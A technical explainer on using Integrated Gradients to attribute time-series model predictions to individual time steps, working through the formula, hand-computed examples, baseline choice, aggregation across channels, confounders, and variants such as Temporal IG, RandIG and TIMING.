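# Integrated Gradients on time series: finding which time steps a model relies on

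## How Integrated Gradients scores each time step

Integrated Gradients (IG) divides a trained neural network's output among its input values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on two image models, two language models and a chemistry model, none of which took a series of measurements as input. But the calculation needs only a network with gradients, and researchers have since applied it to many kinds of time series. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) uses it to see which solar-wind inputs drive a model's detections, and *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses it on heart recordings.

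On a time series, IG gives every measured value a score, called its attribution. The scores along the time axis form an attribution map, which people read as showing which moments the model relied on. Some also use the map to look for confounders, which are patterns that occur with the right answer in the training data but are unrelated to the task.

### The series, the model and the gradient

A time series has T time steps and D channels, where a channel is one of the variables measured at each step. For example, two days of hourly heart rate and blood pressure have T = 48 and D = 2, or 96 values. We write x for the whole series and x(t,d) for the value of channel d at step t. A classifier turns x into one probability per class, while a forecaster turns it into a predicted value for each future step.

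IG explains one output number at a time, so the user has to choose one, F(x). For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the true class or of the predicted class, according to Seldon's software documentation, *IntegratedGradients*. When the model errs, these are different outputs with different maps. With only two classes, the two probabilities sum to 1, so each time step's scores in the two maps have the same size and opposite signs.

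IG gives a forecaster one attribution map for each future step, so a week of hourly forecasts has 168 maps. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) averages such maps into one. IG is linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of each output's scores, so the averaged map is also the map of the average forecast. If a past value raises Monday's forecast and lowers Tuesday's by the same amount, its scores for the two days cancel in the averaged map.

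The gradient of F at x is a set of T × D slopes. The slope for x(t,d) is the rate at which F changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Deep-learning software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

The slope of a model's output with respect to an input can be zero even when the output depends on that input. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient assigns x no importance, even though x is the only input. A fault detector that already outputs a fault probability of 99.9 per cent behaves in much the same way. The vibration at some time step may be the whole reason for that output, but a little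 more vibration would hardly change the probability, so the slope at that step is close to zero.

### The formula

IG gets round the flat region by taking the slope at many points on the way from a reference series, the baseline x′, to the actual series x:

IG(t,d) = [x(t,d) − x′(t,d)] × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(t,d) dα

The baseline represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one for which the model's output is near zero. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) note in *TIMING* that the usual choice in time-series work is a series of zeros. A different baseline can give different scores.

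The number α marks the position on a straight path from the baseline (α = 0) to the real series (α = 1). All time steps and channels move together, so with a zero baseline, the model's input at α = 0.3 is the entire series with every value multiplied by 0.3. The integral is the average slope of the model's output with respect to x(t,d) along this path.

A slope is the change in output per unit of input, so multiplying the average slope by the distance the input moved gives an attribution in the output's units, such as probability or, for a temperature forecast, degrees. In the one-input network above, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full rise in the output.

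When a model has many inputs, IG does the same calculation for each one. At each small step along the path, the change in F is the sum of each input's contribution, which is F's slope with respect to that input times the input's change. IG adds up each input's contributions along the whole path to get its score. The scores therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output on the series minus its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove it for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which includes networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations.

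### Four time steps by hand

Suppose a model reads a series of four steps with one channel and computes

F = x₁·x₂ + 3·x₃ − 2·x₄

The input is (1, 2, 0, −1) and the baseline is all zeros, so the path runs through (α, 2α, 0, −α). F is 0 at the baseline and 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 at the input.

| Time step | Value | Slope on the path | Average slope | Distance moved | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
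| 1 | 1 | 2α | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | α | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The attributions 1, 1, 0 and 2 sum to 4, as completeness requires. Steps 1 and 2 contribute jointly through the product x₁·x₂ = 2, and IG splits this equally between them even though the value at step 2 is twice as large. The larger value changes more from the baseline, but the model output has a smaller slope with respect to it, and the two effects cancel.

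Step 3 gets zero attribution because its value equals the baseline, so the distance moved is zero. This happens even though step 3 has the largest weight in the function and the steepest slope at the input, where the plain gradient is (2, 1, 3, −2). The model does use this step, since a reading of 1 there would have raised the output from 4 to 7. A zero in the map means only that the reading in this series added nothing compared with a reading of zero. Step 4 has a negative value and a negative weight, so its contribution is positive.

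An attribution also differs from the drop in F caused by setting a single step to zero. Setting step 1 to zero removes the whole product and lowers F by 2, twice the step's attribution. Setting step 2 to zero has the same effect, and setting step 4 to zero also lowers F by 2. The three drops add up to 6, more than the output being explained, because the product is counted twice.

### Computing the integral

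No one solves the integral by hand for a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG(t,d) ≈ [x(t,d) − x′(t,d)] × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x(t,d), for k = 1, …, m

In the four-step example, m = 4 gives attributions of 1.25, 1.25, 0 and 2, which sum to 4.5 instead of the correct 4. With m points, the total is 4 + 2/m, so using 50 points reduces the error to 1 per cent.

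*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on this kind of error. For evenly spaced points, the limit is proportional to 1/m (exactly 2/m in the four-step example) and grows with how quickly the slope changes along the path. A model whose output jumps somewhere along the path therefore needs more points than one that responds smoothly. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the error within 5 per cent in most of their applications, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

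Because of completeness, one can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the computed scores with F(x) − F(x′), and raise m if the gap is too large. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the reference page of a software library for PyTorch networks, calls this gap the convergence delta. Captum returns it only on request. By default, Captum uses 50 points, a zero baseline and Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points so that fewer are needed.

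The check only tests the total, not the individual scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the integration error of the summed attributions. Errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel. For F = x₁·x₂ − x₃·x₄, with all four values at 1 and a zero baseline, the true attributions are ½, ½, −½ and −½. Four evenly spaced points give 0.625, 0.625, −0.625 and −0.625. Each score is 25% too large in magnitude, but they still sum to the correct total, zero. Doubling m and checking whether the individual scores change is safer. A small gap is also not evidence for the choice of baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

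IG appeals to people with long series partly because it needs relatively little computation. Each point on the path needs one backward pass, which gives the slopes for every time step and channel. Methods based on Shapley values switch inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in many different orders, and each order takes about one model call per input. For a series of 1,000 steps and 10 channels, that is about 10,000 calls per order. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* gives the computation that Shapley methods need as a reason for preferring IG on high-dimensional sequential data.

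### Three axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG by listing axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, and showing that IG satisfies them. They took this approach because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from strange effects of altering the data.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one value and the model's outputs on them differ, that value receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient violates this rule in the flat region described above. A companion rule, which the 2017 paper calls Sensitivity(b), requires that a value receive zero attribution if the model does not depend on it.

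The sensitivity axiom covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in exactly one feature. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* describes sensitivity more broadly, as a nonzero score for any feature whose difference from the baseline changes the output. But a real time series differs from a series of zeros at almost every step, and in that case a value can affect the output and still score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with Shapley values on such an example, where the output is min(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is zero. Because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, IG gives it the entire output of 1 and gives x₂ nothing, even though setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The Shapley calculation gives each value ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

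Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output on every possible input must have the same attributions, however differently their builders wired them. The 2017 paper compares these two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function. On the input (3, 1), two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, score them differently, whereas IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Captum's tutorial page *Integrated Gradients* reproduces the IG scores in code for the first network, with an approximation error of about 0.00001. IG guarantees equal scores only for networks that agree on every input. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on a test set usually disagree on other inputs, so their maps may differ.

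Completeness is the strongest of the three. It implies sensitivity, because when only one value differs from the baseline, that value must account for the whole difference in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions." If the output is a probability, an attribution of 0.2 accounts for 20 percentage points of a known total. Completeness also lets scores be added over a group of inputs. In their chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the scores of all pairs of bonded atoms added up to 46 per cent of the prediction score. For a time series, the group could be one night out of a week.

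IG attributions stay the same if you shift or stretch the input and baseline together and adjust the model to match, a property that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls affine scale invariance. This is useful with sensors because converting a temperature channel from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, doesn't change the attributions as long as the baseline is converted too. A baseline of 0°C would become 32°F, not 0°F.

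IG is one of many methods that satisfy the three axioms, because any smooth path from baseline to input yields a method that does. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight path because it is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several later proofs that derive IG from other sets of axioms, but cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

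### From channels to time steps

IG returns one score per channel at each time step. A positive score means that the value raised the chosen output compared with the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Ranking time steps requires combining the scores across channels, but scores with opposite signs can cancel when added. The table shows invented scores for three hours of a patient's record, where the output is the predicted probability of death, measured in some small unit.

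| Time step | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Signed sum | Size of signed sum | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| B | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The hour ranked first depends on how the scores are combined. Ranking by signed sum gives the order B, A, C. Ranking by the absolute value of that sum gives C, B, A, and ranking by absolute scores gives A, C, B.

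Signed sums preserve completeness because the totals per step still add up to the change in output. They show which moments pushed the prediction up. But the scores nearly cancel at hour A, where the model relied heavily on two readings that pushed the prediction in opposite directions. Absolute sums give that hour a large total, so they better show whether the model used a moment at all. However, small scores of random sign, which would mostly cancel in a signed sum, accumulate in an absolute one, so a noisy stretch with many channels can look important. Absolute sums also don't add up to the change in output. In the table they total 10.5, while the net change in output is −0.5.

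Papers differ in how they score a time step. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, a software library for explaining time-series models, sums the signed scores over the channels and then normalises, in a variant of IG that moves only the latest time step. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* uses the magnitudes of the scores, which can be added over the leads of a recording or over time. Kraus and colleagues change the formula itself, multiplying the average slope by the absolute distance from the baseline. In the four-step example, this would change the score of step 4 from 2 to −2, and the attributions would no longer sum to the output. Readers of a map with one score per time step need to know which of these rules produced it.

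Positive and negative scores can also cancel when maps are averaged over many series to find the time steps that matter in general. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) average the scores in two ways. The first takes the absolute value of the average signed score, which gives less weight to time steps whose scores change sign between series. The second averages the absolute scores, which highlights steps with large scores in either direction. They keep only the steps that rank high on both. Their scores came from other attribution methods, because the classifier they were explaining has no usable gradients, but the same calculations work for IG. Keeping only these steps suits their purpose, which is to shrink a dataset, but could discard a confounder. An artefact that pushes half of the series towards "fault" and the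 other half away from it would cancel out in the signed average.

### What "confounder" means here

Kraus and colleagues describe a confounder as a pattern that is irrelevant to the task but correlates with it during training. A model can learn the pattern instead of the relevant features, then do well on data that contain it and fail on data that do not. Other authors call this pattern a shortcut or a spurious signal.

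In causal inference, "confounder" means something else, typically a common cause of two variables that makes them move together, but the definition is disputed. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) note that statisticians long used the word for any variable associated with both an exposure and its outcome, and that adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. They propose a narrower definition, in which a confounder is a variable fixed before the exposure that belongs to some minimal set of variables whose adjustment removes the bias. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) still describes the meanings of "confounder" and "common cause" in the literature as "diverse and vague".

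The two senses of "confounder" can refer to different things in the same dataset. Suppose nurses attach an extra sensor to the sickest patients, which leaves a spike in the heart-rate trace. Severity of illness causes both the spike and the deaths, so in causal inference severity is the confounder. In machine learning, the confounder is the spike, because a model that relies on it to predict death would look accurate in this hospital and fail in one where every patient wears the sensor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends calling the spike a "shortcut" and keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning. That would be clearer, but the experiments on time series use the machine-learning sense, so "confounder" has that sense from here on.

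IG analyses only the function F and has no information about how the data arose. It can show at most that the model uses the spike, not that severity causes both the spike and the deaths. A person has to judge whether the spike is irrelevant to the task.

Integrated Gradients can show which time steps a model relies on only if a high score means that the model relied on that step and a low score means that it did not. The formula guarantees neither. For min(x₁, x₂) with positive inputs and a zero baseline, the larger input scores zero, even though setting it to zero would bring the output to zero. High scores depend on gradients at scaled-down copies of the series, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Experiments are needed to determine how often the two inferences hold for trained models on real series.

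## What the mathematics leaves open on sequential data

An IG map can misrepresent what a model relied on for four reasons that follow from the formula. Readings equal to the baseline score zero, negative readings flip the sign of a score, redundant time steps share the credit, and the path passes through series that may be unlike any in the training data. Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem, but some fixes make another of these problems worse.

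### Readings that equal the baseline

In the four-step example, where F = x₁·x₂ + 3·x₃ − 2·x₄ and the input is (1, 2, 0, −1), step 3 scored zero because its reading equals the baseline. The table shows the same calculation with two other baselines.

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
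| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With the baseline (0, 0, 1, 0), step 3 moves from 1 to 0 along the path. The slope is 3 throughout, so the step's score is now −3 instead of 0, even though the model and the series are the same as before. The score changes because a reading of 0 lowers the output by 3 compared with a reading of 1, but changes nothing compared with a reading of 0.

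Changing the baseline from all zeros to (1, 0, 0, 0) shifts step 1's half of the product x₁·x₂ to step 2. Step 1 is assigned none of the product because its value equals its baseline, even though the product would be zero if x₁ were zero. The model's output is zero at both baselines, and both sets of scores sum to 4, so neither the usual advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero nor the completeness check gives a reason to prefer one.

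The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the user has prepared the data. In raw units, a heart rate of zero means a stopped heart, which is itself informative. Kraus and colleagues standardise their datasets, rescaling the values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then use a baseline of zeros. Zero is then the average reading, so IG assigns no attribution to average readings.

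This is a serious limitation when the evidence is an ordinary value. Suppose the pressure in a pump normally swings up and down, and a model detects a stopped pump because the pressure stays at its average for ten minutes. Every reading in that stretch equals the baseline, so they all score zero, and IG spreads the change in output over the rest of the series. Missing readings also score zero if the user fills the gaps with the channel's average. Even if a model has learned that nurses measure some patients less often, the filled-in hours will be blank on the map.

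Language models raise a similar problem, because they represent words as lists of numbers. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that a list of zeros may lie close to a word with a definite meaning. He instead uses the model's "mask" token, a placeholder that stands in for words during training, and reports that this greatly improves IG's results. An ordinary time-series classifier has no such placeholder, so its user has to find a neutral series some other way.

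One alternative is to average over many baselines. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes Expected Gradients as doing this with baselines sampled from the data. This helps when the model responds to a reading because it is average. For example, the function 1 − |x₃| is largest when the reading is exactly average, at 0. A reading of 0 scores +1 from a baseline of 1 and +1 from a baseline of −1, so its average score is 1.

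Averaging doesn't help with a linear term such as 3·x₃, because the same two baselines give −3 and +3, which again average to zero. Zero fairly describes what an average reading contributed compared with a typical one, but it hides the model's use of the step. The separate maps reveal it, because scores that differ between −3 and +3 show that the model would have responded to a different reading.

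### Negative readings

Kraus and colleagues use the absolute distance from the baseline because multiplying by a negative input flips the sign of the score, which they consider undesirable. They say the problem doesn't arise with images because pixel values are never negative.

In the four-step example, this changes the score of step 4 from +2 to −2. The scores then sum to 0, although the output rose by 4.

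The absolute version changes what the sign means. In standard IG, a positive score means that the reading raised the output compared with the baseline. In the absolute version, it means that the average slope is positive, so a higher reading would tend to raise the output. At step 4, the actual reading raised the output but a higher reading would have lowered it, so the score is positive in standard IG and negative in the absolute version. People who look for evidence in favour of a diagnosis usually want the standard sign. The flip that Kraus and colleagues remove makes that sign correct for readings below the baseline.

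For example, suppose a model adds up all the readings in a wave that swings evenly above and below zero. Standard IG gives positive scores at the peaks and negative scores in the troughs, and these cancel over a full cycle, as the readings do. The absolute version gives positive scores throughout, so the wave appears to keep raising the output, although its net effect is zero.

Taking the absolute value doesn't change the size of a score, so ranking individual readings by size gives the same order under both versions. Any calculation that squares the scores also gives the same result. Kraus and colleagues train models with a penalty on the squared scores in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant, and for scores along the time axis this penalty is the same under both versions. Signed sums over channels or time do depend on the version.

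### Redundant steps

Neighbouring time steps often carry much the same information, and a model can respond to a whole pattern without needing any particular part of it. One example is F = min(1, x₁ + … + xₙ), the sum of the readings capped at 1. Suppose all n readings are 1 and the baseline is zero. At position α on the path, the sum is nα, so the output rises until α = 1/n and then stays flat. The average slope for each time step is therefore 1/n, and multiplying it by the reading's change of 1 gives a score of 1/n.

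With n = 50, each step scores 0.02. Setting one step to zero leaves a sum of 49 and an output of 1, so removing steps one at a time suggests that none of them matters. The output stays at 1 until all 50 are set to zero. In the four-step example, removing steps one at a time overstated their total effect. The separate drops added up to more than the whole output because setting either factor to zero made the product zero.

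A long pattern can therefore look faint on the map. An isolated reading elsewhere in the series that adds 0.1 to the output scores five times as much as any step in the pattern, although the whole pattern contributes ten times as much as that reading. Recording the same pattern at twice the sampling rate doubles n and halves every score, even though the model depends on the pattern just as much. For this reason, a confounder that lasts hundreds of time steps, such as a background hum, is easy to overlook.

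IG also divides credit according to the size of the readings, even among steps that could replace one another. Suppose two readings are 3 and 1, and either alone would bring the output to 1. IG gives them scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

Adding the scores over a segment recovers the pattern's full contribution, since the 50 scores of 0.02 sum to 1. Natural units in the data, such as heartbeats or nights, make sensible segments. If the data have none, segments of equal length are easier to compare, because a longer segment collects more small scores by chance.

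The choice of segment boundaries still matters. If a boundary cuts the pattern of 50 steps in half, each half totals 0.5, yet deleting either half leaves the output at 1. A segment's total is the amount of the output that IG assigns to it, and it doesn't predict how the output would change if the segment were deleted.

### Scaled-down series

With a zero baseline, a heartbeat at α = 0.1 has its usual shape and timing but a tenth of its height. Jang and colleagues object to this path for two reasons. First, scaling all time steps together preserves the relations between them, so IG never measures what happens when one time step changes and the others stay fixed. Second, the scaled-down series may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's slopes there may have little to do with how it handles real series.

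Two small models illustrate the second objection. One computes min(1, x₁) and the other min(1, x₂). Suppose that in every real series both readings lie between 1 and 3. Then both models always output 1 on real data, so no test on that data can distinguish them. For the input (2, 2), the path is within the range of the data from α = ½ to α = 1, where the slopes are zero, so all the credit comes from the first half of the path. IG gives step 1 the full score of 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, purely because the models behave differently on series that never occur.

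Networks that standardise each series internally are an extreme case. If a network first subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, the later layers receive the same input for a series and for a copy scaled to a tenth of its height. The output therefore stays constant along the path and jumps only next to the baseline. The slopes grow in proportion to 1/α, so the computed scores get larger as the user adds more points near zero. Unless some points fall within the jump, the scores also sum to about zero instead of F(x) − F(x′), a failure that the completeness check detects.

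### Moving one time step at a time

Enguehard designed Temporal IG, part of the *Time Interpret* library, to stay closer to real series. For each time step t, the method cuts off everything after t, keeps all earlier steps at their real values, and moves only the readings at t from the baseline to their real values. Writing x(t) for all the channels at step t, the formula is

TIG(t,d) = [x(t,d) − x′(t,d)] × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x(1), …, x(t−1), x′(t) + α(x(t) − x′(t))) / ∂x(t,d) dα

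Within each shortened series, completeness still holds for the one step that varies. The scores at step t, summed over the channels, equal the model's output on the series up to t minus its output on the same series with step t set to the baseline. Temporal IG therefore measures how much the newest reading changed the prediction when it arrived. With only one channel, this difference is the score at step t, so two model calls compute it exactly, without gradients.

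Temporal IG suits a monitor that issues a new prediction every hour. It is less suitable for explaining the final prediction, because an early reading gets no credit for its combined effect with a later one. In the four-step example, suppose zeros replace the steps that Temporal IG cuts off. When step 1 arrives, the product x₁·x₂ is still zero, so step 1 scores 0. When step 2 arrives, the product jumps to 2, and step 2 gets all of it. The four scores are 0, 2, 0 and 2. When steps are redundant, the earliest one gets the credit instead. With min(1, x₁ + … + xₙ), the first step brings the output to 1, so it gets all the credit and the later steps score 0.

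Temporal IG also needs a model that accepts series of different lengths, and it takes much more computation than IG. The program in *Source code for tint.attr.temporal_ig* processes the shortened series one at a time, using 50 path points for each by default. A series of 1,000 steps needs 50,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 50 for standard IG, although many of the 50,000 are on short series. The normalised scores defined in *Time Interpret* are not in the units of the output, but the code returns a separate, unnormalised score for each channel.

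By default, the program keeps only the last step's scores from each shortened series, but an optional setting also returns scores for the earlier steps. Completeness doesn't apply to those earlier scores, because the code multiplies each step's gradients by its distance from the baseline even though the path holds that step fixed. The library's Time Forward Tunnel also cuts the series off at t, but when combined with IG it moves all the steps up to t together, which brings back the scaled-down path.

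Sequential IG, which Enguehard developed for language models, also moves one element at a time but keeps the rest of the sequence, including later elements. The scores for an element's features add up to the change in output when the baseline replaces that element. For a series with one channel, Sequential IG is therefore the same as setting each step to its baseline in turn and recording the drop in output. With several channels, the integral only divides that drop among the channels. Before the final normalisation, the scores in the four-step example are 2, 2, 0 and 2, which sum to 6. For the redundant pattern, every score is zero.

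In Enguehard's tests on three language models and three sets of film reviews, Sequential IG did better than IG in most comparisons. The tests masked the 20 per cent of words with the highest or lowest scores and measured how the prediction changed. This suits Sequential IG well, since its score for a word is the effect of masking that word. The computation grows with the length of the sequence. Explaining 2,000 of the longer reviews took about five days on one graphics processor for each of the two larger models. Sensor recordings can be far longer than a review.

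### Keeping part of the series fixed

Jang and colleagues look for a middle way between moving everything and moving a single step. Their method, TIMING, builds on two simpler ones. In MaskingIG, a mask M has an entry of 1 for each value that moves and 0 for each value that keeps its real reading throughout. With a zero baseline for the moving values, and with M multiplying x entry by entry,

MaskingIG(t,d) = x(t,d) × M(t,d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(α·M·x + (1 − M)·x) / ∂x(t,d) dα

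For one mask, this is ordinary IG with a baseline that keeps the fixed values and sets the rest to zero. The scores of the moving values sum to the model's output on the real series minus its output on that baseline. Fixed values score zero, so a single mask can't produce a complete map.

RandIG draws many masks, in which each entry is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. A value's score is its average over the masks in which it moves:

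RandIG(t,d) = E[MaskingIG(t,d) given that M(t,d) = 1]

In the four-step example with p = 0.5, half of the masks that move step 1 also move step 2, and step 1 scores 1, as in standard IG. In the other half, step 2 stays at 2, so the slope for step 1 is 2 throughout and its score is 2, which makes its average score 1.5. Step 2 also averages 1.5 by the same reasoning, while steps 3 and 4 keep their scores of 0 and 2 because they don't interact with any other step. The scores sum to 5, although the output changed by only 4.

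For any p, the sum in this example is 6 − 2p. At p = 1, all the values move together and RandIG is the same as IG, with a sum of 4. As p approaches 0, each value almost always moves alone, and the sum approaches 6, the sum for Sequential IG.

The total still has an interpretation. Multiplied by p, it equals the average drop in output when each value is randomly set to zero with probability p. Here that is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. But this is an average over many partly erased series, so RandIG scores, unlike IG scores, can't serve as shares of one known change in output.

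TIMING uses the same average but fixes whole segments of the series instead of scattered points. The program draws n segments, each in a randomly chosen channel, with a random start and a length between a set minimum and maximum. Readings inside the segments stay at their real values while all the others change. Jang and colleagues argue that neighbouring readings are meaningful together, so segments preserve more of the series' structure than isolated points do. For intensive-care records with 48 hourly steps and 32 channels, their default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours.

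Running a full IG calculation for every mask would be slow. With 50 path points, 100 masks would take 5,000 gradient evaluations. Jang and colleagues prove that, if the slopes are bounded, averaging the slopes over the masks at each path point and then integrating gives the same answer. TIMING therefore draws one new mask at each path point:

1. Multiply the series by α, then restore the real readings inside the randomly chosen segments.
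2. Compute all the slopes and discard those inside the restored segments.
3. Repeat for the next value of α, with new segments.
4. Average each value's remaining slopes and multiply by the value.

The shortcut needs only as many gradient evaluations as standard IG, but its scores vary randomly between runs. The amount of variation also differs along the series, because segments have to fit inside it and so cover the middle more often than the ends. With the default settings above, a value in the middle of the 48 hours stays fixed at about 73 per cent of the path points, and a value in the first hour at about 16 per cent. With 50 path points, the middle value's score therefore averages about 13 slopes and the first-hour value's score about 42. Running TIMING several times shows whether the ranking of the middle hours is stable.

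Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING isn't complete, and present this as a trade-off for examining many contexts. For redundant patterns, the loss of completeness is greater than they suggest. With min(1, x₁ + … + xₙ) and all readings at 1, a single fixed step holds the output at 1, so every moving step has a slope of zero. RandIG gives a step credit only when all the other steps also move, so its score is pⁿ⁻¹/n. The table compares the methods on the four-step example and on a redundant pattern of ten steps. Its scores omit the final normalisation, and the missing later steps for Temporal IG are filled with zeros.

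| Method | Scores in the four-step example | Sum | Scores in a redundant pattern of ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 4 | 0.1 each |
| Temporal IG | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 1 for the first step, 0 for the rest |
| Sequential IG | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 6 | 0 each |
| RandIG, p = 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 2 | 5 | About 0.0002 each |

Summing the scores over the pattern recovers its importance under IG, where the total is 1, but not under RandIG, where the total is 0.002. TIMING has the same weakness as RandIG whenever a fixed segment overlaps the pattern, which is likely when segments are long. Step 3 scores zero in every row because its reading equals the zero baseline and all four methods multiply by the distance from that baseline. None of the changes to the path fixes this.

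It is also uncertain how far fixed segments solve the out-of-distribution problem. They bring each point on the path closer to the real series, but a series can be close to a real one and still look like nothing in the data. At α = 0.1, a recording may have a heartbeat at full height next to others a tenth as tall, with a sudden jump at the edge of each segment. Whether a network handles this more sensibly than a uniformly faint recording depends on the network. TIMING outscored IG in its developers' tests on real series, but those tests measure the effect of removing readings, not which path is more realistic.

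In *Delta-XAI*, Kim et al. (2026) propose Shifted Window Integrated Gradients to explain why an online monitor's prediction changed. They include past observations in the integration path, aiming to reduce out-of-distribution effects.

### Reweighting the slopes

Myana and colleagues keep the same path but change how the method uses the slopes along it. They are concerned that a tiny change to an input can drastically alter an IG map while the prediction stays the same. At each small step along the path, their method, ERIG, divides the change in the output among the inputs in proportion to exp(g²/τ), where g is the input's slope and the user sets τ. A large τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a small τ gives almost all of the change to the inputs with the steepest slopes. The shares always sum to 1, so the scores still sum to F(x) − F(x′).

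The tests in the paper used image classifiers. When pixels were revealed or removed in order of their scores, ERIG beat the strongest alternative by an average of only 0.44 per cent. Its maps were about 47 times as stable as the next-best method's. Some of that stability comes from spreading credit more evenly, and Myana and colleagues note that too large a τ makes the inputs hard to tell apart.

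On time series, the method has drawbacks that image tests wouldn't reveal. Each input's share depends on the slopes, not on how far the input moved. In the four-step example, with τ = 3 as Myana and colleagues recommend, step 3 receives about 3.0 of the total of 4, although its reading equals the baseline and contributed nothing to the change in output. An input that has no effect on the model's output has a slope of zero but still gets a positive share, since exp(0) = 1. At each point on the path, all the inputs receive credit of the same sign, so one reading can't appear as evidence against another. ERIG may make a noisy map more stable, but it uses the same scaled-down series as IG.

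### Dependence that the data never reveal

Even if every series on the path were realistic, each slope would still describe a change to one value while all the others stay fixed, and neighbouring values in real series rarely change that way. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) isolates this problem with two-step series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first.

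In the simplest version, the two readings are always equal, so a model that computes x₂ and one that computes 2·x₂ − x₁ give the same output on every series in the data. For the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives the scores 0 and 1 for the first model and −1 and 2 for the second. The scores differ because the slope for x₁ measures how the output would change if x₁ changed and x₂ didn't, which never occurs in the data. The path doesn't cause the difference, since every point on it also has two equal readings.

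The paper counts the nonzero score for step 1 as an error, on the principle that two models with the same outputs on all realistic data should have the same attributions. In its experiment, IG and Temporal IG both gave step 1 a score of 0.20 in the model with the hidden dependence, where the principle requires zero. Both methods passed the two easier checks, giving step 1 a score of zero when the model used only step 2, even though the two readings were correlated, and a positive score when the model used step 1.

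Three other methods, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, replace a reading with a plausible or smoothed value instead of computing slopes. All three gave step 1 the required zero in the model with the hidden dependence. But they largely missed the real dependence in the model that used step 1 openly, where FIT and WinIT also gave it zero and Dynamask gave it only 0.01.

The principle also conflicts with the purpose of TIMING. Jang and colleagues keep some readings fixed to see what the model does when the usual relations between time steps break down. The conflict comes from two meanings of "rely on". x₁ is irrelevant to 2·x₂ − x₁ if we ask which readings affect the predictions on data like the training data, but it matters a great deal if we ask what happens when a sensor fails at the first step and the two readings no longer agree.

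People looking for confounders usually need the second answer. A model that uses the spike from the extra sensor and a model that uses the patients' symptoms may agree on all the training data and differ only on data from a hospital where the spike no longer goes with severe illness. A method that depends only on the models' behaviour on the training data would give them identical maps. IG can tell them apart, but only through gradients in a region where there are no recorded patients to check the model's behaviour against.

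## When the model relies on a frequency and not on a moment

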